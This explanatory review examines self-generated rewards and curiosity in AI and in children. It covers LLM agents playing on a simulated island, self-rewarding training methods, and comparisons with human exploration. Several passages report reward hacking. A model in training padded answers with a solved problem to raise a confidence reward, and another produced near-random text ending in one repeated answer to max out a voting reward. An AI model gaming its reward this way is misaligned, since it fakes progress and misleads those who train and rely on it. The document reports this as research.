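One simple design has a memory of recent events, a mechanism that copies events from this memory into a list of motives, and a planner. Suppose a robot with this design sees a ball roll off a table. The copying mechanism adds "ball rolls off table" to the list. The planner works out that the robot should pick up the ball, put it on the table and push it. When the ball falls, the robot deletes the motive, and the copying mechanism soon adds another.

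No part of this robot computes a reward, and success doesn't strengthen the actions that led to it. But the robot can still learn how balls roll and how hard to push them. Evolution could favor such a mechanism if animals that had it knew more when they later had to catch food or escape. The animals wouldn't have to foresee this benefit or enjoy the activity.

A defender of reward could reasonably describe the robot's pursuit of a single motive as seeking a hidden reward of 1 for satisfying it. Over a longer period, however, the robot can behave differently from a learner that tries to collect as many of these rewards as possible. Such a learner has a reason to influence its own motives. It could watch only events that are easy to copy, such as a finger tapping on a table, and then tap all day. Sloman's robot has no such reason, because its planner only works on the motives it is given. The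 two designs behave alike only if the learner ignores all rewards beyond its current motive.

The design is an alternative to reward as a mechanism, but it still needs built-in guidance. A robot that copies everything it sees would try to smash a cup after seeing one break, and might start a fire after seeing one. As with Wörgötter's reflexes, a designer still has to make choices, in this case which events the robot copies, when it should try to prevent an event instead of repeating it, and which motive takes priority when two conflict. These rules partly serve as preferences, though they don't have to rank balls above cups or name any particular goal.

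### Thirteen agents on an island

In October 2026, Cloos and colleagues at MIT reported an experiment in which they gave a language model a virtual body and no task. They placed 13 agents, all called Eko, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours. It received text lists of objects and their positions, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The first message to each agent was "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

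The agents got no reward during these 30 hours, and the model's connections didn't change. Every hour, the researchers restored the island and started a new conversation, so the agents could carry over only what they had written in their files.

Eight agents climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. One used the ring as a basketball hoop, set up cubes as bowling pins and spelled its name with 31 cubes. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, another drew a different figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. A third surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground.

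One agent recorded a juggling marathon of 50 catches. It later found that it had caught the cube again too quickly for the cube to have flown, so it canceled the record and tried again under stricter rules. A learner that only maximized its count of successes would have kept the record.

The agents had no set task, but they did have some direction. They were given a file that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this file and with shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the description of Eko's personality didn't cause the variety. But these agents still had files with instructions for recording what they did and learned, and the program still prompted them to continue.

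The prompting and the hourly restarts probably mattered. In earlier trials, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers began restarting them and clearing their memory. Children usually keep playing without this kind of intervention.

### What the agents learned, and what they brought with them

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 new agents. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, while only two of the new ones did. The island had only twelve cubes, so to build a third tower, an agent had to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates more.

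The researchers then deleted particular notes to test whether those notes were responsible. One agent's average fell from six towers to two without its notes about the rock. Another agent had discovered and noted that a cube flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a cube onto the Spire.

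Notes could also do harm. One agent had written that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers got taller after the researchers deleted this false belief. When the task was to build the tallest tower, experienced agents did no better overall than new ones.

These results show that the agents learned from what they had chosen to do, but not that free play teaches more than assigned practice, because the comparison agents had no earlier experience of the island.

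Cloos and colleagues argue that memorized examples can't fully explain the agents' behavior, since the island was new and the agents learned things about it that helped them later. This argument is convincing for the agents' knowledge but less so for their goals, because nothing on the island could have taught them about basketball, sailboats or the constellation Cassiopeia. Wright (2026) notes in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* that the agents arrived with a vast store of knowledge, even though they had never used this body before.

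Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, acknowledges this, calling Eko "an artifact that learned from our culture" and mentioning that Anthropic's engineers trained it. Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) quotes his remarks from MIT Technology Review. The cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu adds that the agents might be imitating people or trying to follow the prompt. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt, whose criteria for animal play the researchers used, agrees that the behavior meets some of them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

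Comparing models gives the best evidence about where the goals came from. Cloos and colleagues gave the same island and the same description of a curious personality to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground. Anthropic's models also differed from each other. An AI model judging the transcripts gave Opus about five times as many points for playful behavior as the smaller Haiku. So the island and instructions weren't enough to produce the variety. Much of it must depend on the model or the coding program it ran in.

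The comparison doesn't separate the effect of human text from that of later training. All these models learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of games and of people amusing themselves. Companies then trained them further, partly with outside rewards for helpful answers and completed tasks. Either stage could have made Claude more inclined to invent challenges. Running the same experiment on a model before and after its reward-based training would help separate the two effects.

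## Can language models improve without outside rewards?

The models behind the island agents first learned to predict human writing, a stage researchers call *pretraining*, and then learned from outside rewards that depend on people. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to replace those rewards with signals that the model itself produces. Early results were surprisingly good, but the improvement often didn't last.

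### What people supply

In training with human ratings, the language model learns to maximize the average of

score − β × drift

where the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices, drift measures how far the language model's word choices have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Any flaw in the reward model becomes a flaw in the reward.

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with an automatic check. They still depend on answers and tests that people supply, and many questions have no answer that a program could check.

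Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Each answer gets a reward, r.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*, (r − average reward) / standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For example, if two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO only needs numbers to compare, so researchers can change the reward without changing the rest of the training.

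### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's own confidence as the reward. At each step of an answer, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The reward, called *self-certainty*, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

r = −(1 / (n × V)) × sum over steps and tokens of ln(V × p)

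where n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is a token's probability. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, a step with probabilities of 50 and 50 percent would score 0. A step with 90 and 10 percent would score 0.51, and one with 99 and 1 percent would score 1.61.

The formula doesn't use the correct answer. Its reward is almost the opposite of a curiosity reward, which steers a system toward things it can't yet predict. The method relies on the observation that language models tend to be less confident when they lack the knowledge to answer.

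Zhao, Kang and colleagues tested their method, Intuitor, on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 7,500 math problems without the answers. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the model trained with Intuitor, the same model trained on the true answers, and a version that used the model's most common answer in place of the true one.

| Test | Before training | True answers | Most common answer | Confidence |
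|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code returns) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model's confidence did slightly worse than rewarding correct answers on math but better on code, even though all the training problems were math. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the two rewards tied on MATH-500 at 75.0 percent. With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the confidence reward raised the math score from 43.6 to 47.6 percent, and the correct-answer reward raised it to 49.4 percent.

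The reward was also easy to exploit. When the researchers measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 steps. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this in their experiments. But the original settings failed on the 7B model, which kept moving on to unrelated problems after solving the one it was given. The researchers had to simplify the prompt, slow down the learning and sample more answers.

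### Letting the answers vote

A second method rewards agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and used the reward

r = 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra math training, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American high school math contest, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500.

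Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers to the test questions. Voting produced nearly as good a result.

A small calculation shows when voting helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model answers it five times, and each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five answers are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

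So the vote picks the right answer about 68 percent of the time. If each answer has only a 40 percent chance of being right, that falls to about 32 percent. Voting therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If each round of training made the model as accurate as its own majority vote, a model that began at 60 percent would go to 68, 81 and then 95, while one that began at 40 would fall to 32, 19 and then 5. Real training moves in smaller steps, but in the same directions. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, but doesn't change which answer that is.

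Math questions usually have many possible wrong answers. If a model is right only 30 percent of the time but its mistakes are scattered among them, the correct answer can still get the most votes, so a low starting score doesn't rule out improvement.

A model's average score can also rise while its accuracy on some questions falls. Suppose a test has 70 questions on which the model is right 60 percent of the time and 30 on which it is right 40 percent of the time. Its average is 54 percent. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer to each question, it gets the first 70 right and the other 30 wrong, and its score rises to 70 percent without any new knowledge.

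TTRL did better than this. On a set of contest problems called AMC, a smaller Qwen math model scored more than 20 points higher after training than its majority vote had scored before. The model may have improved partly by learning habits that helped on many questions. Before training, it got only 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, barely more than the 22.3 percent it got on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2 percent were right. This suggests the model could often solve easy problems before training but kept writing without giving a usable answer.

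Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call the "lucky hit". On the AIME questions, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37 percent of the time, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched what the true answer would have given. Suppose the right answer is 3, and the model answers 7 twice and gives eight other wrong answers once each. The vote wrongly picks 7, but the eight other answers still correctly get 0. But the 92 percent makes the reward look better than it is. In this example, only the two 7s earn a reward, so training still makes the model more likely to answer 7.

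### Problems the model sets itself

Rewards based on confidence or voting don't require known answers, but people still wrote the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent the problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. For example, the model might write a program that sorts a list and returns the third number, and choose the input 5, 2, 9, 4. A Python interpreter runs the program and gets 5. The model then has to predict this output from the program and the input. In other problems, it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several example inputs and outputs.

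The interpreter rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs. It also checks the solutions. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the rewards are

solving: 1 if the solution is right

proposing: 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A wrong solution in the right format gets −0.5, and a badly formatted response gets −1. The model is also rewarded for proposing problems. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, it gets 0.875 for proposing it. If four succeed, it gets 0.5, and if all or none succeed, it gets nothing. The reward for proposing is therefore highest for the hardest problems the model can solve at least once, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

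Qwen2.5-7B-Coder started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised its average score on coding and math tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model trained with verifiable rewards on human-written problems scored 48.6, after training on 57,000 math problems.

This comparison is unfairly favorable to Absolute Zero because the two models had different starting points. The comparison model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, it reached only about 46.8. On math alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored 45.8, compared with 39.1 for the best 7B Absolute Zero model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the overall average from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-written math problems raised it to 20.5. For these models, invented problems were roughly as useful as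 thousands of human-written ones, but not clearly better.

### When training continues

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, also trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 52.4 to 58.3 percent in the first 20 steps, then fell to 45.4 percent by step 80.

Most of the early gain came from formatting. Before training, the model gave 291 right answers, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and didn't count. At step 20 it gave 289 right answers and only one was in the wrong format. By step 40 the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper says 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

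Zhang and colleagues argue that confidence rewards at first correct a model's underconfidence but later make it overconfident. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a recheck, became rarer during training. In one example, an untrained model found the right answer to an algebra problem but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training, the model gave the right answer in a short response. After 80 steps, its response was still short but contained an arithmetic mistake.

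A version of Qwen2.5-3B that already followed instructions well had little to gain from better formatting, and its score fell from 63.6 to 49.6 percent. A small model with extra math training improved from 53.2 to 67.0 percent and hadn't begun to decline by step 80.

These results conflict with the stable training reported for Intuitor, which used the same reward, model and training problems. After 60 steps, roughly one pass through the problems, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 49.6 percent, while Intuitor's reported score was 61.2 percent. Different training settings may explain the gap, but a method that sensitive to its settings is risky to use where nobody has the true answers to check its results.

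Voting can fail more severely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 contest problems with a voting reward. At first the model improved as fast as one trained on true answers. After 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy began to collapse while its reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the maximum voting reward because identical answers always agree.

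Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the right moment, which they identified using the true answers to 1 percent of the problems. They could train on only the one-third of problems where the original model's answers agreed most. Or they could collect the original model's votes once and keep them fixed. Fixed votes helped, although a frozen judge of confidence had failed in the Intuitor experiments. The likely reason is that a fixed vote gives each question a particular answer to match, whereas a model can raise its confidence score by adding irrelevant text.

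The TTRL models avoided this collapse partly because they trained on small sets of questions. The AIME has only 30, and once the model answers each one the same way every time, all its rewards are equal and it stops learning. It doesn't have to settle on a single answer to give to thousands of new questions.

In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues compared many rewards of this kind in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They derived a common mechanism, "sharpening", in which the model becomes more certain of what it already preferred. In their experiments, every such method first improved the model and then made it worse. When the decline began depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the truth, and less on details of the method. This is a considerable retreat from the "unbounded lifelong learning" mentioned in the TTRL paper, of which Yuxin Zuo was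 also a lead author.

Researchers are still trying to solve this problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to differently worded versions of a question, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. Neither method helps if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the answers, which can reject a wrong answer even when it is the most common one, but this reintroduces an outside check.

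### Rewards from a coin toss

Improvement after training on a self-generated reward doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the true answers. An early version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

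The size of these gains is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated how well the models performed before training. Graphcore's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the starting score as 49.4 percent in the paper and 64.3 percent in other evaluations. If the higher figure is right and the final scores stand, true answers added about 14.2 percentage points and random rewards about 6.5, less than half the gain the paper reported for random rewards.

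*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Llama and OLMo2, an open American model, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. The review describes three competing explanations:

- *The algorithm favors old habits.* GRPO limits how much the probability of a token can change in one update. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 2 percent can rise only to 2.4, while one at 90 percent can rise all the way to 100. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already does often. For Qwen, this included a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
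- *The model had seen the test.* Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.
- *Stronger models benefit more.* One group found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and argued that the effect of GRPO's limit is too small to explain them.

These explanations could all be partly true. In each, the model already had the ability before it was trained with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters too. It trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The instruction seems to elicit useful behavior, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

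Random rewards don't explain all the results with confidence and voting. Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, a model that confidence rewards had improved. But the results on Qwen's math models, which showed the largest gains from voting, need the most caution.

### Old ability or new

Rewards based on a model's confidence or on voting among its answers mostly bring out abilities it already had from pretraining, so they help little when those abilities are weak. Intuitor failed to improve an untuned Llama model whose math score was near zero, and TTRL gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but only 17 on the hardest. Both rewards depend on the model's own outputs, so they can't reveal when its most confident or most common answer is wrong.

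The improvement still has value. A model that solves a problem every time is much more useful than one that solves it on one attempt in five. A model can also learn from one question a way of reasoning that helps on another.

Rewards based on true answers may work partly in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such rewards made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt but no more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. The study covered models available at the time, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit. Its results do suggest that an average score is a weaker test of new ability than a count of the problems that the trained model can solve but the original couldn't in many attempts.

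Absolute Zero is more likely to add ability, because the Python interpreter gives the model information it didn't have. A model may assign nearly all its probability to a program returning 4, and running the program can show that it returns 5. But pretraining made a large difference. The overall gain was 5.7 points for a 3B coding model and 13.2 for a 14B one, and the coding version of Qwen gained more than the general version.

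He and colleagues classify the interpreter's result as an external reward, even though the model invents the problem. They also tested rewards based on checking the model's solutions, using problems that are easier to check than to solve. In this preliminary experiment, the model kept improving without the collapse they saw with rewards based on confidence and voting.

Other outside help is easier to overlook. Voting needs a program that can extract final answers and tell whether they match, so it works well for math but not for essays. Someone also has to decide when to stop training, and Shafayat and colleagues used true answers to make that decision. Other methods reward a model for predicting the next part of an existing document, which needs no new labels but takes its answers from what people have already written. An interpreter can check new programs for as long as the model writes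 them, but it can only show what a program does, so someone still has to decide whether the program is worth writing.

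## How closely does self-generated reward reproduce human learning?

A machine could resemble a human learner in at least three ways. It could behave like a child while it learns, for example by playing with things that are no use for its task. It could learn from as little experience as a child does. Or it could keep acquiring new skills for as long as it runs. A machine could do one of these without the others. A program could make the same mistakes as a toddler and still need a thousand times as much practice, and a program that learned one game as fast as a child might never learn anything else.

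### Playing Crafter without a goal

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Psychologists and computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had adults, children and programs explore the survival game Crafter. Players move around a grid, collect materials, build tools, and have to find food and water. The game records "achievements", many of which depend on earlier ones. For instance, players must collect wood before they can build a table.

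The human players watched a short video about the buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what to aim for, and they saw no score. The analysis covers 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. The researchers had recruited 51 children but left out those under 8 because the game was too hard for them.

They compared these players with three kinds of reinforcement learner, training 13 copies of each for a million steps. The first received a self-generated reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, based on Burda and colleagues' random-network method. The second received one for visiting varied situations. The third received an outside reward of 1 the first time it reached each achievement in a round, plus small rewards for gaining health and small penalties for losing it.

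Adults explored better than both kinds of self-rewarding learner on all five of the study's measures, which included how many achievements a player unlocked and how much of the map they visited. The learner with the outside reward also beat the self-rewarding ones on most measures, and it matched the adults on the average share of achievements per round. It had an advantage on that measure because its reward counted the same achievements. But all three learners used the same algorithm, so the self-rewarding learners' poor exploration must be at least partly due to their rewards.

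The difference in experience was much larger. The learners needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach a similar level. People took about 500 steps in their first 100 seconds. At that pace, a full 20-minute session is about 6,000 steps, and a million steps would take about 56 hours.

Some of this gap comes from what people already knew. Crafter closely resembles Minecraft, which 77 percent of the children and 54 percent of the adults had played. Even those who hadn't would know that wood comes from trees and that skeletons are probably dangerous. The learners started with no such knowledge, although their input labeled what was in each square, so they never had to learn to recognize a tree. The study therefore shows that people explore a new game with far less practice in that game than the learners, but not how much of this difference is due to a better reward.

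### Do people maximize curiosity?

Lidayan and colleagues also calculated three curiosity measures from the record of each player's game: *entropy*, *information gain* and *empowerment*. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were, and information gain measured how new the player's actions were in those situations.

Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Entropy rose quickly at the start and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking new situations may be most useful early in exploration, and seeking control later.

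The result for information gain has changed between versions of the study. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop paper, reported that entropy, empowerment and information gain were all associated with better exploration in people. The 2025 version found this consistently only for entropy and empowerment. The published version, Frontier's *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), again reports an association for all three, though information gain is more weakly related to children's progress than the other two.

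The way the researchers measured information gain may help explain why it is less reliable. In the 2025 version, trying an action for the first time in a given situation adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the score. The second try adds 0.41 and the tenth adds 0.10. A player without any wood could therefore score well by pressing the button for building a table in front of every kind of object, even though nothing would happen.

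A correlation between exploring well and a curiosity measure doesn't show that people try to maximize that measure. Some of the correlation here is built in, because the researchers defined a situation by what the player was facing, what they were carrying and whether their health or supplies had just gone up. A player who collects a first piece of stone unlocks an achievement and also enters a new situation, because the stone is now in the inventory. Someone who cared only about making tools would end up with high entropy without seeking variety. Length of play could also matter, since a player who quits early has had less time to unlock achievements or meet new situations.

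This is clearer with the programs in the same study, because their rewards are known. The learner rewarded for achievements reached about the same entropy and empowerment as the one rewarded for unfamiliar situations, though the achievement reward included neither measure. The learner rewarded for variety ended up with less entropy than the other two, probably because its reward used a different description of the game. So we couldn't have worked out which learner had which reward from the records of play alone, and it is no easier to work out people's rewards that way.

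In an earlier study, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) took a similar approach to programs. They collected the play of seven agents in three Atari games and Minecraft, then calculated the curiosity measures afterward. All three measures correlated more strongly with how closely an agent's play resembled a human's than with the reward it earned from the game. Two of them, entropy and information gain, also correlated with human-like play more strongly than the game's reward did. These results are evidence about human-like behavior, at least in these four games, but not about what the human players wanted, since a person who wants to win may also see a lot of the game.

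To find out what people seek, researchers can build a learner for each candidate reward and check which learner best predicts people's choices. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues compared four such models, including one that seeks novelty and one that seeks information gain, and favored the novelty model. Comparing models this way is better than correlating totals, but it can only identify the best of the candidates included.

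The children in the Crafter study may have guided their play by stating goals aloud, which none of the formulas describe. Many of them talked to themselves as they played, and about 21 percent of their remarks stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", compared with 10 percent for adults. Children who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements per round, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions showed no such link. If this holds up, it would fit the idea of Sigaud and colleagues that children set themselves particular goals and talk themselves through them. But the correlation comes from only ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues say it needs to be tested in a larger study planned in advance.

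### Seven explanations for a two-month-old

Other researchers have built models of infants and compared their behavior with that of real infants. In Rochat and Striano's pacifier experiment, two-month-olds, but not newborns, sucked differently when they could control the pitch of a sound. Spisak and colleagues considered seven things that might change between birth and two months: how strongly the infant tries to predict the sound, its preference for new sounds, its fatigue, its strength, its memory, and the noise in its hearing and in its movements.

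Spisak and colleagues put these factors into two models. One was a reinforcement learner with a self-generated reward, which rose when a sound differed from the previous one or matched the model's prediction, and fell when sucking took effort. The other had no reward signal and adjusted its network directly to reduce the corresponding errors. They then tried many combinations of settings to see which led to the infants' behavior.

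Memory was the only factor that helped in both models, and its effect was modest, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.28. A preference for new sounds made the reinforcement learner much less like a two-month-old, with a correlation of −0.66. Spisak and colleagues suspect that this preference interfered with the algorithm, which already had a bonus for varied behavior.

The simulations included 20 infants of each age. Newborns remembered only the last sound, and two-month-olds remembered the last five. With the reinforcement learner, 17 of the 20 two-month-olds made more presses near the threshold when they could control the pitch, compared with 9 of the 20 newborns. This agrees with the original experiment. Real two-month-olds also pressed more gently on average when they had control, but in this model the effect was larger in the newborns.

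The models show that a simple self-generated reward can lead to behavior like an infant's. They are weaker evidence that real infants work this way, because Spisak and colleagues chose the settings by looking for the behavior they wanted to explain. Memory also wasn't the only difference between the simulated ages, since only the two-month-olds had a preference for new sounds. If memory is the right explanation, the change at two months is in the learner rather than its reward.

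The reinforcement learner needed more experience than infants did. Each simulated infant went through the whole experiment ten times, while the real infants had a single nine-minute session.

### Networks that choose their own lessons

A University of Cambridge team tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explore, and used the data to design curiosity-driven neural networks (abstract reprinted in Bownds, 2026, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*). The team trained the networks under physical constraints like those of a brain and let them choose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practice. The networks could combine what they had learned to handle new tasks. Their structure came to resemble that of an adult brain, and their connections developed in a similar way to human ones.

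Some further details come from DoNews' *研究发现好奇心驱动类脑结构演化*, a short Chinese news item written by an AI model, so they need some caution. It reports that the infant data came from eye tracking and that the team trained thousands of networks. A network moved on to another task when its rate of learning crossed a set threshold, so this kind of curiosity is related to learning progress. Judged by their pattern of connections, not by how well they could think, highly curious networks developed to the equivalent of a human age of about 20, while less curious ones stopped at about 9.

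Bownds, who admits to being unqualified to judge the details, warns that matching a few properties of the brain doesn't show that infant brains develop by the same algorithm. The physical constraints are another reason for caution, because networks with brain-like limits might well develop some brain-like wiring whatever they practice. According to the abstract, the results came from combining curiosity with those constraints, not from curiosity alone. The comparison between more and less curious networks is therefore the most informative part. Even in that comparison, the researchers supplied all 20 tasks, and curiosity determined only which one came next.

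### A robot that knocks things over

The third simulation is about language. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a simulated robot to follow commands. *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026. The robot has two wheels, a camera, touch sensors and an arm like a crane's. Each command combines a verb, a color and an object, as in "watch magenta pillar". With six verbs, six colors and five objects, there are 180 possible commands. Ten robots practiced 60 of them, and the researchers tested them on the other 120.

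The robots received an outside reward for carrying out the command. Curious robots also received a self-generated reward for information gain, measured by how much each observation changed the robot's beliefs. Whenever a robot performed one of the 180 actions, a tutor's voice named it, even if the command had been different.

After 60,000 rounds of training, curious robots succeeded at 85.1 percent of the commands they had never practiced, while robots without curiosity succeeded at 41 percent. After 120,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8 percent. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that curiosity helped the robots learn language twice as fast, which is about right. Curiosity sped up learning to handle new commands but, as Tinker and colleagues acknowledge, wasn't necessary for it.

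The robots also depended on people throughout. They had an outside reward in addition to their curiosity, and the best ones were curious about the tutor's voice as well as what they saw and touched. When the researchers cut the vocabulary to 48 possible commands and again trained the robots on a third of them, curious robots succeeded at only 29 percent of the commands they hadn't been trained on, worse than robots without curiosity did with the full vocabulary.

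In some ways the robots behaved like children. Halfway through training, they often knocked objects over instead of doing what they had been told. They had a clear reason to do this, because they were rewarded for events that changed their beliefs, but OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes the behavior as surprising, since no command required it.

The robots also made a mistake typical of toddlers. English-speaking children often say "went" at first, switch to "goed" once they notice the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". Tinker and colleagues created a similar exception by swapping the meanings of two commands. Nine of the ten robots learned the swapped commands, got worse at them as they picked up the general pattern, and then improved again. By the end, their success on these commands averaged 51 percent and ranged from 5 to 90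 percent.

However, this similarity is only weak evidence about self-generated reward. Tinker and colleagues note that Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network from the 1980s went through the same stages without a curiosity reward. The pattern seems to arise in many systems that learn a rule and its exceptions together.

The robots needed tens of thousands of rounds to master 180 commands, whereas Tinker and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants aged 10 to 11 months learned a pattern from four examples. The comparison is a little unfair because the robots started from nothing, while the infants had spent most of a year moving about and listening to people. Jun Tani, who heads the OIST group, says the robots "are not thinking like children" and that their world is very abstract compared with a child's.

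### Gopnik's case for children

Alison Gopnik, who took part in the Crafter study and in the debate with David Abel, thinks children can do something important that AI can't. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) makes the case through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, visitors to a village offer to make soup from just a stone. The villagers add carrots, onions and meat to improve it, then marvel at what a stone can do. In the case of a language model, the algorithm is the stone, and the villagers are the people who wrote the text the model learned from and rated its answers.

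Gopnik lists two papers in *Theoretical and Review Papers* that add to the argument. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Gopnik and three colleagues call large AI models "cultural and social technologies". On this view, a language model is more like a library than a child, because it gives people access to what other people have found out. The other paper, written with Eunice Yiu and colleagues, reports that children and adults pay attention to what they can control when they test how something works.

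The Eko agents in the island experiment had no task and still made discoveries, which counts against the claim that AI can't discover anything by acting without a set goal. According to *Media Monitor*, Antonio Norelli, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that the field had lacked "a machine that can learn by itself" without demonstrations or rewards from an intelligent outsider.

A library can't make discoveries. But the villagers had already filled Eko's pot, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine could make them from a child's starting point.

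*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports an experiment in which adults and language models tried to work out the rule governing a "blicket detector", a device psychologists use to study how people learn about causes. Certain objects, called blickets, set it off. Under one rule, any single blicket is enough, and under another it takes several together. Participants could test any combinations they liked. Some of the best models came close to adults in working out the rule, but they often explored less efficiently. Both adults and models found the second rule harder.

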